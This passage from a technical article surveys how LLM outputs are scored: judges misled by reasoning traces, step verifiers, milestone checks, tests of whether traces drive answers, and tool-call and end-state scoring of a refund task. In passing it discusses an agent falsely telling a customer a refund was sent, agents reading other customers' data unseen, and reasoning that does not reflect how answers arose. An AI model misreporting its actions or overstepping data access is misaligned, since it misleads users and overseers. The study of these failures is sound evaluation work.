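| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
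| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.6% | 94.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 46.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's were correct. After reading the traces, the weak judge accepted far too many answers from both models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in Qwen3-8B's traces and became more accurate overall, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled all three judges, probably because they were more convincing.

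On grade-school mathematics, the trace raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct and the judge accepted 99% of them, so it did barely better than a judge that accepts everything. On 140 answers to harder problems, half of them right and half wrong, the trace lowered agreement from 80.0% to 56.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 95.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o.

Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of each trace, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. When the same statements came at the end, GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 39.2%.

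With a reference answer, a judge has less reason to rely on how convincing the trace is, so the effect may be smaller. Newer judges, or judges that reason before they reply, may also resist the effect better. But the trace adds little when there is a reference, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The trace may also contain retracted answers that confuse the comparison. Flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, as Tu and colleagues point out, and a judge that reads the reasoning may reject that answer.

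It is therefore better to give the judge the question, the reference and the extracted answer, but not the trace. If a model also has to extract the answer, the evaluator can split the work into two requests, so that the model comparing the answers never reads the trace. An evaluator who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound can assess the steps separately.

### Testing a judge against people

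A judge's accuracy depends on the questions and on the models it grades, so an evaluator needs to test it on a sample of the actual answers. Ideally, two people label each answer independently, using the same instructions as the judge but without seeing its verdict. Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with 1,000 answers, 200 from each of their five collections. Cohen's kappa was 0.93 overall and at least 0.91 in every collection.

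A practical way to choose the sample is to draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers. The evaluator has people label 100 of the accepted answers and 100 of the rejected ones, and they find 4 wrong answers in the first group and 20 correct answers in the second. The estimated number of correct answers is then

$$800 \times 0.96 + 200 \times 0.20 = 808$$

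The judge's total of 800 was almost exactly right, partly because its errors cancelled out. It accepted about 32 of the 192 wrong answers (17%) but rejected only 5% of the correct ones, a difference that the overall agreement of 93% doesn't show. The errors may no longer cancel if another model gives more wrong answers or more persuasive ones, so each model in a comparison needs its own sample.

If a sample of 100 accepted answers contains 4 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. That range is too wide to separate two models whose scores differ by a few points.

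Reviewing a sample of cases where two verifiers disagree, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, is a way to find errors with little effort. To estimate the overall error rate, the evaluator must also know how often the verifiers disagree and check some cases where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

Comparing two judges can show where grading may be unreliable, though it can't replace human labels. Zhang and colleagues graded their results with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and a smaller Qwen3 model. UMA's average over 13 benchmarks was 75.9% with DeepSeek and 77.3% with Qwen3. But on a benchmark for classifying sentences from medical abstracts, DeepSeek accepted 9.0% of the answers from a system called Mem1, while Qwen3 accepted 45.4%.

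## Judging the steps of a reasoning trace

A verifier that compares only final answers will accept this reply to the tank question:

> Dividing 240 by 15 gives 17. The tank is nearly empty in the last minute, so that minute doesn't count. The answer is 16 minutes.

The reply makes two mistakes that cancel out. Such cases are common on hard problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark in which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems came with flawed reasoning. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other ways to reach a correct answer by luck, such as ruling out multiple-choice options by something close to guessing.

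Steps can also be correct but unnecessary. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had graduates in relevant subjects annotate 1,236 long traces from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. On average, 27% of the sections were redundant. The models also stopped to reconsider their work, but about 68% of these reflections did not help them reach the right answer.

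### Four ways a step can fail

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many criteria in use into four categories. *Groundedness* means the step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it. Some researchers call this factuality, but that term often doesn't cover whether a step copies the question's numbers correctly. *Validity* means the step contains no error and follows from what came before. *Coherence* means earlier steps supply everything the step relies on. *Utility* means the step helps reach the correct answer.

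Each row of this table makes one change to the 38-word tank solution that served as a reference earlier, so that it fails one criterion:

| Criterion | Change to the solution | Problem | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | "holds 250 litres" instead of "holds 240 litres" | The question gives 240 | 0.97 |
| Validity | "after 18 minutes" instead of "after 16 minutes" | 240 ÷ 15 is not 18 | 0.97 |
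| Coherence | "Doubling 8" instead of "Dividing 240 by 15" | Nothing explains the 8 | 0.92 |
| Utility | Adds "A litre of water weighs about a kilogram." | True, but no help | 0.90 |

(The 8 is the number of two-minute periods it takes to drain the tank, so the step is true, but a reader can't tell where it came from.)

ROUGE-1 falls in every row, most of all for the harmless remark about weight. An overlap score can show that a step differs from the reference, but not whether the step fails any of the criteria, or which one.

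A method that works for one criterion may not work for another. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a test in which a model trained to recognise entailment judged groundedness well but scored more than 10 points below language-model judges on validity.

### Entailment and information gain

An early alternative to overlap scores was ReCEval, which Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RECEVAL*. It needs no reference solution. It splits each step into claims, treats one as the conclusion and the others as premises, and computes three quantities:

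1. The probability that the premises entail the conclusion, according to a model trained on pairs of sentences.
2. One minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts anything in the question or an earlier conclusion.
3. The information gain, which is how much easier the step makes it to predict the answer.

If â is the answer that the trace reaches and s₁, …, sᵢ are its steps, the gain from step i is

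$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(\hat a \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - \log p(\hat a \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "16 minutes" a probability of 0.2 before the division step and 0.8 after it. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. The remark about the weight of water would probably leave the probability at 0.2, for a gain of 0. However, the formula uses the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, so a false step can also have a high gain if it makes a wrong answer much more likely.

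For each quantity, a trace gets the score of its worst step. Prasad and colleagues tested this scoring by inserting errors into worked solutions and measuring Somers' D, the correlation used in the *ROSCOE* study. ROUGE-2 compared each solution with the text of the problem.

| Inserted error | ROUGE-2 | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up content | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Swapped content | 0.14 | 0.39 |
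| Repeated step | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The results were much weaker on model-written solutions with real errors. ReCEval's correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on grade-school mathematics and 0.22 on questions about a passage, compared with 0.28 and 0.19 for the best earlier methods.

ReCEval has not performed well on traces from newer models. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, had five models write reasoning about factual claims, then made the traces progressively worse. ReCEval's correlation with the amount of damage was between 0 and 0.05 for all five models. The correlation was 0.06 to 0.10 for an average of ROSCOE's scores, 0.03 to 0.04 for an LLM judge, and 0.24 to 0.29 for their own score, MarODE,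 though they designed both MarODE and the damage. On one of four sets of human judgments, ReCEval did slightly better than MarODE, 0.26 against 0.23.

### Trained step verifiers and judges

A *step verifier*, usually called a process reward model, is a language model trained to score each step of a trace. The training labels can come from people who mark each step as right or wrong. A method that takes less human work is to cut the trace after a step, have a model finish it several times, and label the step with the share of these continuations, called *rollouts*, that reach the correct answer.

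Rollouts measure a step's utility, meaning how often it leads to a correct final answer, rather than its validity. If a model writes "240 divided by 15 is 17" but corrects the mistake in nine of ten continuations, the false step gets a label of 0.9. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results and found that verifiers trained on rollouts were considerably worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects such rollout labels with a language model, which is prompted to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

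An LLM judge needs no special training. An evaluator can ask it whether a whole trace is correct, where the first error is, or whether one step follows from the steps before it. He et al. tested models on a harder task, finding every section of a trace that contained an error. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%, calculated over sections rather than words. The best step verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2%, and a version ten times larger scored 26.4%. The judges did worse on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000–3,000, while the verifiers, which assess sections in order, scored about equally low at both lengths. Most of the models recognised calculation errors more often than errors of strategy. All of them date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may do much better on the same traces.

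Rubrics can also assess how an argument is built, rather than whether each step is right. *TRACE*, presented at ICML 2026, looks for elements such as claims, supporting evidence and self-checks, using categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument. On 26,300 answers from seven reasoning models, its scores correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.74. The scores are useful for describing how models reason, but a well-built argument can still contain a false number, as in the reply that subtracts a minute from 17, which makes a claim and gives a reason for it.

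### Checking values against a gold trace

A program that generates a problem can also compute every intermediate result. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) used this to build an engineering benchmark, which they have since updated with models from 2026. Each of its 150 templates is Python code that chooses realistic values, works through the governing equations, and writes both the question and a *gold trace*, a full solution with an exact value for every quantity. Three experts had to approve each template.

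Their evaluator compares values instead of wording. Suppose the 240-litre tank drains at 15 litres a minute while a pipe adds 5. The net loss is 10 litres a minute, so the tank is empty after 24 minutes. The values 10 and 24 are *milestones*, which are numbers that the gold trace states and the question doesn't. A response reaches a milestone if it contains a value within 0.5% of it, allowing for a fixed set of unit conversions. "The net outflow is 10" and "it falls by 10 litres every minute" count equally. Milestone coverage is then

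$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{milestones reached}}{\text{all milestones}}$$

An LLM judge considers only the milestones that this search misses, which are 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model. It is given the question, the response, and the name and value of each missing milestone, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. It decides whether the response reached the milestone, didn't need it, or missed it. Only "reached" earns credit, so a good solution that writes 240/(15 − 5) = 24 without stating the net loss would probably get a coverage of one half.

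The evaluator also recalculates any arithmetic it can read in the response and flags results that don't follow from the numbers shown. The judge then checks the unflagged steps. On 300 expert-labelled responses, the value search agreed with the experts on milestones with an F1 of 0.926, and adding the judge raised this to 0.958.

These are the results for the five models with the best final answers, out of 11:

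| Model | Final-answer score | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.922 | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 0.912 | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.892 | 7.5% | 3.3 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 score almost the same on final answers, but Claude's correct answers contained a flagged calculation over 20 times as often. Claude shows more arithmetic, so it has more chances to make mistakes, but GLM-5.3-Flash shows nearly as much and has far fewer flags. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on, though a flag can be as minor as a wrongly rounded last digit. The evaluator reads only the response, not any reasoning that the provider returns separately,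 so the model may have made some of these mistakes while writing up a result it had already worked out correctly.

The small differences in milestone coverage mean less. Claude and DeepSeek don't differ reliably on this measure, and a model may score higher only because it stays closer to the gold route.

Coverage is more informative for wrong answers. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, compared with at most 17.5% by chance. When experts read 137 wrong answers from four models, they attributed most of them to calculation slips. A final-answer score gives these the same mark as solutions that were wrong from the start.

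Checks that match numbers miss errors that don't change the numbers. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. None of the automatic checks found any, and each of the four LLM judges caught at most about a third. In the expert-labelled responses, the arithmetic and judge checks together found 36% of the flawed steps that led to correct answers.

### Abandoned branches and corrected errors

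Many of these methods assume that a solution proceeds in a straight line. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the usual rule, that a chain is correct only if every step is correct, and acknowledges that it stops working once a model can go back and repair a mistake. Take this trace:

> Dividing 240 by 15 gives 18. But 15 times 18 is 270, which is too much. Since 15 times 16 is 240, the answer is 16 minutes.

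ReCEval's rule gives the whole trace the score of its false first sentence, even though the answer doesn't depend on that sentence. A judge that looks for the first error would also stop there.

Longer traces make it hard even to tell which steps are wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, follow Qwen3-8B through a logic puzzle. At step 66 the model splits the problem into two cases. At step 90 it contradicts the assumption behind the first case, and at step 112 it correctly abandons that case. A step verifier misses the error at step 90 and flags step 112 instead. Word overlap also fails to reveal repetition. At step 88 the model works out again what it established at step 68, but the two steps share no n-grams.

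Their alternative, ARBOR, has a language model translate each step into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. A program then builds a tree of the results and open branches, and checks each new step against it. Experts reviewed the steps that each method flagged as unsupported, and confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags and 9% of the step verifier's. The verifier was at a disadvantage because it was built for mathematics, while the tests used logic puzzles, number games and planning. ARBOR also depends on tasks with exact rules, where a program can work out whether a branch could still lead to a solution.

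Whether a corrected error should count against the model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator checking whether the reasoning supports the answer should count only the steps the answer relies on, which don't include the false "18" in the tank trace. The evaluator still needs to check that no later step uses a retracted value.

Abandoned steps matter when judging how reliably or efficiently a model reasons. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured the share of steps in abandoned branches across ten reasoning models. Among traces for the same question, those with a lower share were more often correct, for every model in both mathematics and science. When they removed failed branches from traces that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially. The rejected work had apparently still been influencing the models.

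But not every detour is a bad sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that early, isolated corrections often occur in correct traces, while serious backtracking that clusters late is more typical of wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high in traces with a derivation that didn't follow from earlier results, but barely changed in traces that abandoned a workable branch. Abandoning such a branch usually made the trace longer, and the model spent a median of about 21% of the trace elsewhere before returning.

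An evaluator can report two figures, one for errors that the final answer depends on and one for errors that the model corrected. A single average over all steps would mix the two and lower a model's score for errors it had corrected.

### Whether the answer depended on the written steps

Even a trace with no errors may not show how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this with rollouts. After each step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. If Vₜ is that share after step t, the importance of the step is

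$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks look alike, the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed this share by more than 0.1 in either direction. In the main test, only about 2% of steps from Qwen3-1.7B were consequential. When the model's answer was wrong, the step that stated the answer was most often the consequential one. They suggest that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

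They then asked LLM judges to identify the consequential steps from the text. Perfect agreement was impossible because the rollouts vary, so they estimated the highest achievable score. The best judge scored one-ninth of that limit. Models trained specifically for the task reached about half the limit on wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones.

The judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. A useful step can also score zero. For example, the answer may depend on dividing 240 by 15, but a capable model will do that division in almost every continuation, so writing it down doesn't change the model's chance of answering correctly.

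Removing steps tests their importance more directly. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that five models could solve only by reasoning. They cut each trace off at the point where the model had enough to answer, then deleted sentences one at a time, keeping each deletion if the model still answered correctly at least four times in five. When they used the model's internal activations to choose the order of deletion, 18% to 31% of the sentences remained on average, depending on the model and the problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the order from the text, 31% to 43% remained, and in every comparison this was more than remained with a random order. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time when classifying individual steps as removable or not, compared with 50% for guessing.

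Some of the deleted sentences may still have helped the model write the ones that stayed. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a similar test, counting a step as necessary if the answer changed without it. On grade-school mathematics, 88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary, but only 5% of those written by Claude Opus 4.6. They call reasoning with few necessary steps "decorative", but on easy problems a strong model may simply fill in the missing step.

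Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided part of this difficulty by cutting the trace off after each token and forcing an answer. They compared the original answer's probability at each point with its probability after the full trace. If the two are nearly equal throughout, the model's answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

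They used this to follow Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as they trained it on 40 tasks with rewards only for correct final answers. The importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended close to zero on 18. On tasks where the finished traces had little influence and were too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without a trace gave similar or better accuracy. A score for the steps of those traces would therefore measure only how well the model writes explanations.

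## Scoring tool calls, tool results and the end state

When a model uses tools, the result the user wants may not be in the text at all. Suppose customer 302 asks a shop's model to refund order 5127, a kettle that cost £40. The reference trajectory looks up the order, looks up the customer's bank account and sends the money back:

```
get_order(order=5127)
get_customer(customer=302)
issue_refund(order=5127, amount=40, account=8841)
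```

The first two calls only read information, and neither depends on the other, so the model can make them in either order. The third call moves money, but a model could skip it and still write "Your refund is on its way", which would be a good reply if it were true.

Counting each tool name, argument name and value as one token, the reference has 13 tokens. Here is how three other trajectories score against it:

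| Trajectory | Did the customer get the right refund? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same calls, with the two lookups swapped | Yes | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Same calls, but with account 8814 instead of 8841 | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Same calls, with the refund sent again after a timeout | It depends | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU both score the trajectory that pays a stranger higher than the one that only swaps two lookups. Token F1 ranks the two correctly because it ignores order. For the same reason, it would give 1.00 to a bank transfer in which the model had swapped the payer and the payee.

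In the last row, the refund service didn't respond, so the model repeated the call. The customer receives £40 if the first call failed, but may receive £80 if it went through and only the confirmation was lost. The calls are identical in both cases, so any score based on their text is the same for both outcomes.

### Text that the model didn't write

Tool results can change an overlap score even when the model's work stays the same. Suppose the two lookups return records that total 100 tokens, a length that depends on how the shop's database was designed. If the evaluator includes these records in both the reference and the response, the trajectory with the wrong account shares 112 of 113 tokens and its F1 rises from 0.92 to 0.99. If only the response includes them, a fully correct trajectory scores 26/126, or 0.21.

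Tool results can also contain the answer the evaluator is looking for. The customer's record includes the account number 8841, so a search of the whole log for "8841" succeeds even if the model sent the refund to 8814. An evaluator who wants to score the model's own text should remove the tool results first, but keep a copy to check whether the final reply agrees with them.

Live services cause another problem, because a weather forecast or web search may return something different tomorrow. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recorded the results of every search in their test at one point in time and gave every model those same results.

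### Correct calls and similar replies

API-Bank was an early benchmark for tool use, with 73 working tools and 314 conversations containing 753 calls. Li and colleagues reset the databases to their default contents before each test. They counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the call human annotators had chosen, and returned the same results, but they scored the reply that followed with ROUGE-L.

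| Model | Correct calls | ROUGE-L of replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2% | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.2% | 0.427 |
| Lynx-7B | 39.6% | 0.379 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 16.4% | 0.219 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.2% | 0.032 |

GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5, but its replies scored lower. ChatGLM and Alpaca made about the same number of correct calls, but ChatGLM's replies scored seven times as high. In the simplest of three kinds of task, where the model already knew which tools were available, replies from Lynx, a version of Alpaca trained to use tools, scored 0.433 and GPT-4's scored 0.369, although 63.7% of GPT-4's calls were correct, compared with 49.9% of Lynx's.

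A reader who had only the ROUGE-L column would pick the wrong model for a task that depends on tool calls. ROUGE-L may still have scored the replies correctly, because the prompt for testing replies supplies a tool call, so a model could write a good reply even if it couldn't have made the call itself.

The accuracy figures have a parsing problem like the one in answer extraction. GPT-4 sometimes made several calls at once, against its instructions, and the evaluation software couldn't parse them. Unparseable calls made up 18% of GPT-4's errors, though some may have been the right calls in the wrong format.

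Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolQA*, scored only the final answer and ignored the calls. A model could use any tools in any order. The 1,530 questions cover subjects such as flights, coffee prices and a fictional person's diary. One question is whether a certain flight from Los Angeles to Chicago was cancelled or diverted. The researchers wrote a program to find each correct answer in the data, then put it and the model's answer into the same format and checked whether the two matched exactly.

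This avoids penalising a valid route, but a correct answer isn't evidence of tool use if the model already knew it. Zhuang and colleagues therefore chose data that models were unlikely to have memorised. Without tools, ChatGPT answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones correctly, while the best results with tools were 43.1% and 8.2%. These are 2023 models, but the large gap on easy questions shows that the questions tested tool use.

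Final-answer scoring suits questions, where the user wants the answer itself, but not the refund task, because a model can write "I have refunded £40 to your account" whether or not the money has moved.

### When accuracy rises and ROUGE falls

API-Bank's two scores covered different parts of the response. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it scored a system called RE-TAB by both accuracy and overlap on the same questions. In RE-TAB, a model answers questions about tables by applying tools that filter, sort or add up the rows, and it receives a numerical reward after each step. The researchers compared RE-TAB with a model that writes code and with one that uses the same tools without the reward.

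| Model and question set | Measure | Code | Tools | Tools with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, WikiTableQuestions | Accuracy | 44.90% | 59.18% | 67.35% |
| | ROUGE-L | 37.94% | 17.25% | 8.67% |
| GPT-oss-20B, WikiTableQuestions | Accuracy | 56.12% | 62.24% | 69.39% |
| | ROUGE-L | 50.08% | 42.43% | 30.55% |
| GPT-5.4, WikiTableQuestions | Accuracy | 78.43% | 88.24% | 90.20% |
| | ROUGE-L | 64.08% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
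| GPT-4.1 nano, MMQA | Accuracy | 22.78% | 32.91% | 60.76% |
| | ROUGE-L | 17.50% | 29.79% | 49.52% |

For GPT-4.1 nano on WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose by 22 points while ROUGE-L fell by 29 points and BLEU fell from 36.74% to 4.65%. Choosing the method with the highest ROUGE-L would have meant choosing the least accurate of the three. The reported uncertainty in accuracy is about 7 points either way, so the difference between the two tool methods is less certain than the difference between code and tools with reward.

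According to a note in the paper, the scores are low because the models often answered in full sentences when the reference was a short phrase, which is another case of the length problem. The main text nevertheless describes BLEU and ROUGE-L as showing "similar trends" to accuracy.

ROUGE-L isn't always misleading. On MMQA, a set of questions that each involve several tables, both measures rose for GPT-4.1 nano, and on WikiTableQuestions they rose or stayed level for GPT-5.4. But someone who has only the ROUGE-L scores can't tell whether they are misleading in a given case.

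Changes in ROUGE-L can be misleading in size as well as direction. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano attempt each question several times and used the rewards to weight a vote between the answers. Its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 67.35% to 81.63%. ROUGE-L rose much more, from 8.67% to 63.83%, probably because the winning answers were shorter.

RE-TAB's reward is itself a kind of overlap score. It turns the current table into text, finds the longest common subsequence between that text and the question, and divides by the length of the table text:

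$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{question},\ \text{table text})}{\text{length of table text}}$$

A table that keeps the relevant columns and drops irrelevant rows gets a higher reward. In single attempts with the step-by-step tools, adding this reward improved accuracy for all six models on all three question sets, by 2 to 28 points. The paper therefore contains both a helpful overlap score and a misleading one. The reward compares versions of one table for one question, so it only has to indicate whether the last step made the table more relevant. It is a weak measure of correctness, as its correlation with whether the final answer was right was only 0.29.

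*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model choose at each step whether to view a table as text or as an image. Following standard practice, the paper reports accuracy for six sets of questions and BLEU for a seventh, FeTaQA, which asks for answers in sentences. TableLlama-7B, an older model trained for table tasks, had the highest BLEU in the comparison, 38.38, but averaged only 37.77% accuracy on the other six sets. Qwen3-VL-8B with TABQAWORLD had a BLEU of 31.78 and an average accuracy of 85.67%.

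This is weaker evidence than the RE-TAB results because the two measures cover different questions, and TableLlama could really be better at FeTaQA. It seems more likely that its training taught it to write like the references. When the underlying model stayed the same, BLEU and accuracy rose together. Adding TABQAWORLD to Qwen3-VL-8B raised BLEU from 13.89 to 31.78 and average accuracy from 73.77% to 85.67%.

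### Matching the parts of a call

A tool call has a fixed structure, so software can parse it into a tool name, argument names and values, and compare each part separately. Spacing and the order of the arguments then don't affect the result.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, used this kind of comparison as a reward for training models. It has three parts. The first is the number of tool names that the response and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second does the same for the argument names of each reference tool and adds up the results. The third counts the values that match exactly. If the reference has T tools and V values, the score is

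$$S = \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{argument}} + r_{\text{value}}}{1 + T + V}$$

When the refund call has the wrong account, its tool name and argument names still match, as do two of its three values, so that call alone scores (1 + 1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 3), or 0.8. All three calls together score 8/9, or 0.89. The formula improves on ROUGE-L and BLEU because swapping the two lookups doesn't lower the score. But an answer with the wrong account still gets nearly full marks, and a second identical refund call wouldn't lower the score, because the formula works with sets of names.

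Partial credit makes sense in training, where a model that gets most of a tool call right should score higher than one that calls the wrong tool. It makes much less sense in a test of whether the model can be trusted with refunds, where a call should pass only if every argument that matters is correct.

Argument values need the same kinds of equivalence rules as final answers, so that "40.00" matches "40". The rules must also accept a call that leaves out an optional argument when the reference includes it with its default value. A free-text argument, such as a search query or an email to the customer, may have hundreds of acceptable values, so an evaluator would need an LLM judge or a check on what the call achieves.

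Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, were more cautious about similarity to a reference. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. Their reward gave the most weight to a correct final answer, less to proper use of the calculator, including whether the model's calls agreed with what the calculator returned, and the least to similarity to a reference trace. Similarity counted only when the answer was correct or the model had used the calculator well enough. Otherwise, they argue, a model could learn to copy the surface structure of a good solution even when its calculations were wrong.

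### From single calls to whole tasks

A model that usually gets single calls right can still fail many long tasks. If a task needs ten calls and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models' tool use, scores single requests separately from conversations with several turns. In the results Lin and colleagues list for models from 2025, Amazon Nova Pro did better than DeepSeek-R1 on single requests (81.8% against 78.2%) but worse on conversations (34.8% against 44.5%). GPT-5 scored 65.6% on single requests and 28.5% on conversations. Current models may do much better, but models can still rank differently on the two kinds of score.

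### Running the calls and checking what changed

An evaluator can run the calls on a copy of the real system, as API-Bank did, instead of comparing them as text. This settles many questions of equivalence automatically. If the refund tool treats "40" and "40.00" as the same amount, both calls produce the same record.

Comparing only the returned results can be misleading, because a wrong call can return the same result as a right one. A search for a customer who doesn't exist and a search with a misspelled name may both return "not found". A refund tool may return "success" for any valid account, including the wrong customer's. For calls that change something, the evaluator also has to check the database.

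The strictest version of this idea ignores the individual calls and compares the *end state*, meaning the contents of the database or files when the model has finished. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench (2024) used this method. For the refund, the expected end state has one new record, a payment of £40 for order 5127 to account 8841, and no other changes. This check is right on every row of the first table. It accepts the swapped lookups and rejects the wrong account. After a timeout, it accepts the repeated call if the customer received one refund and rejects it if they received two.

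An evaluator that looks only for the refund record will pass a model that also cancels the customer's other orders, so it has to check the rest of the end state too. But the comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as the time of the refund or an automatically generated reference number.

The same approach works for files. If a user asks for a spreadsheet sorted by date, the evaluator can open the saved file and compare its rows with the expected ones, regardless of whether the model sorted them with a built-in command or its own program.

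End-state checks have blind spots of their own:

- **Requests for information.** A weather question leaves nothing to compare, so the evaluator has to check the answer.
- **Requests that the model should refuse.** If the refund breaks the shop's rules, the correct end state is the same as the starting state. A model that crashes immediately would pass.
- **Harm that leaves no record.** A model could read another customer's details on the way to a correct refund, and the database would look the same afterwards.
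- **More than one good outcome.** The customer might be equally happy with a refund or a replacement, but the expected state may contain only one of them.

For most tasks with real effects, it makes sense to check both the end state and the final reply. A model that issues the correct refund but tells the customer it refused would pass the end-state check and fail the reply check. An evaluator can find harmful reads by searching the log for calls the model should never make, without needing a reference for the rest of the trajectory.

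### One reference among many valid trajectories

Evaluators sometimes want to know how the model reached its result, for example to find out where it went wrong. Comparing its trajectory with a reference trajectory has the same problem as comparing wording, because the model can make different tool calls and still reach the correct result.

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, used three scores of this kind:

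- *Tool-set F1* compares the sets of tools that the model and the reference used.
- *Sequence similarity* is the longest common subsequence of calls, divided by the length of the longer trajectory. It is ROUGE-L with calls as the words and a slightly different denominator.
- *Prefix match* measures how much of the reference the model follows before its first departure from it, with more weight on the early calls.

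If these scores compare only the names of the tools, as their descriptions suggest, the refund trajectories score as follows:

| Trajectory | Tool-set F1 | Sequence similarity | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups swapped | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Wrong account | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refund sent twice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The wrong account gets full marks on all three. The harmless swap gets zero on prefix match because its first call differs from the reference.

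Ouajdi and colleagues reported these scores separately from the quality of the answers because they knew that several trajectories can solve the same task. Their method of making tasks shows how common this is. They began with 676 outlines, each a series of roles such as finding a company, retrieving its accounts and calculating its growth. More than one tool could often fill a role, so they tried different combinations and kept the 2,587 trajectories that ran successfully. A language model then wrote user requests to match each trajectory. A model given one of these requests may reasonably choose a different tool for the same role and lose marks for it.

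They used the trajectories to train Qwen3.5 models and tested them on 200 tasks. These are the results for three versions of the model with 9 billion parameters:

| Version | Tool-set F1 | Sequence similarity | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with thinking on | 0.53 | 0.29 | 53.5% |
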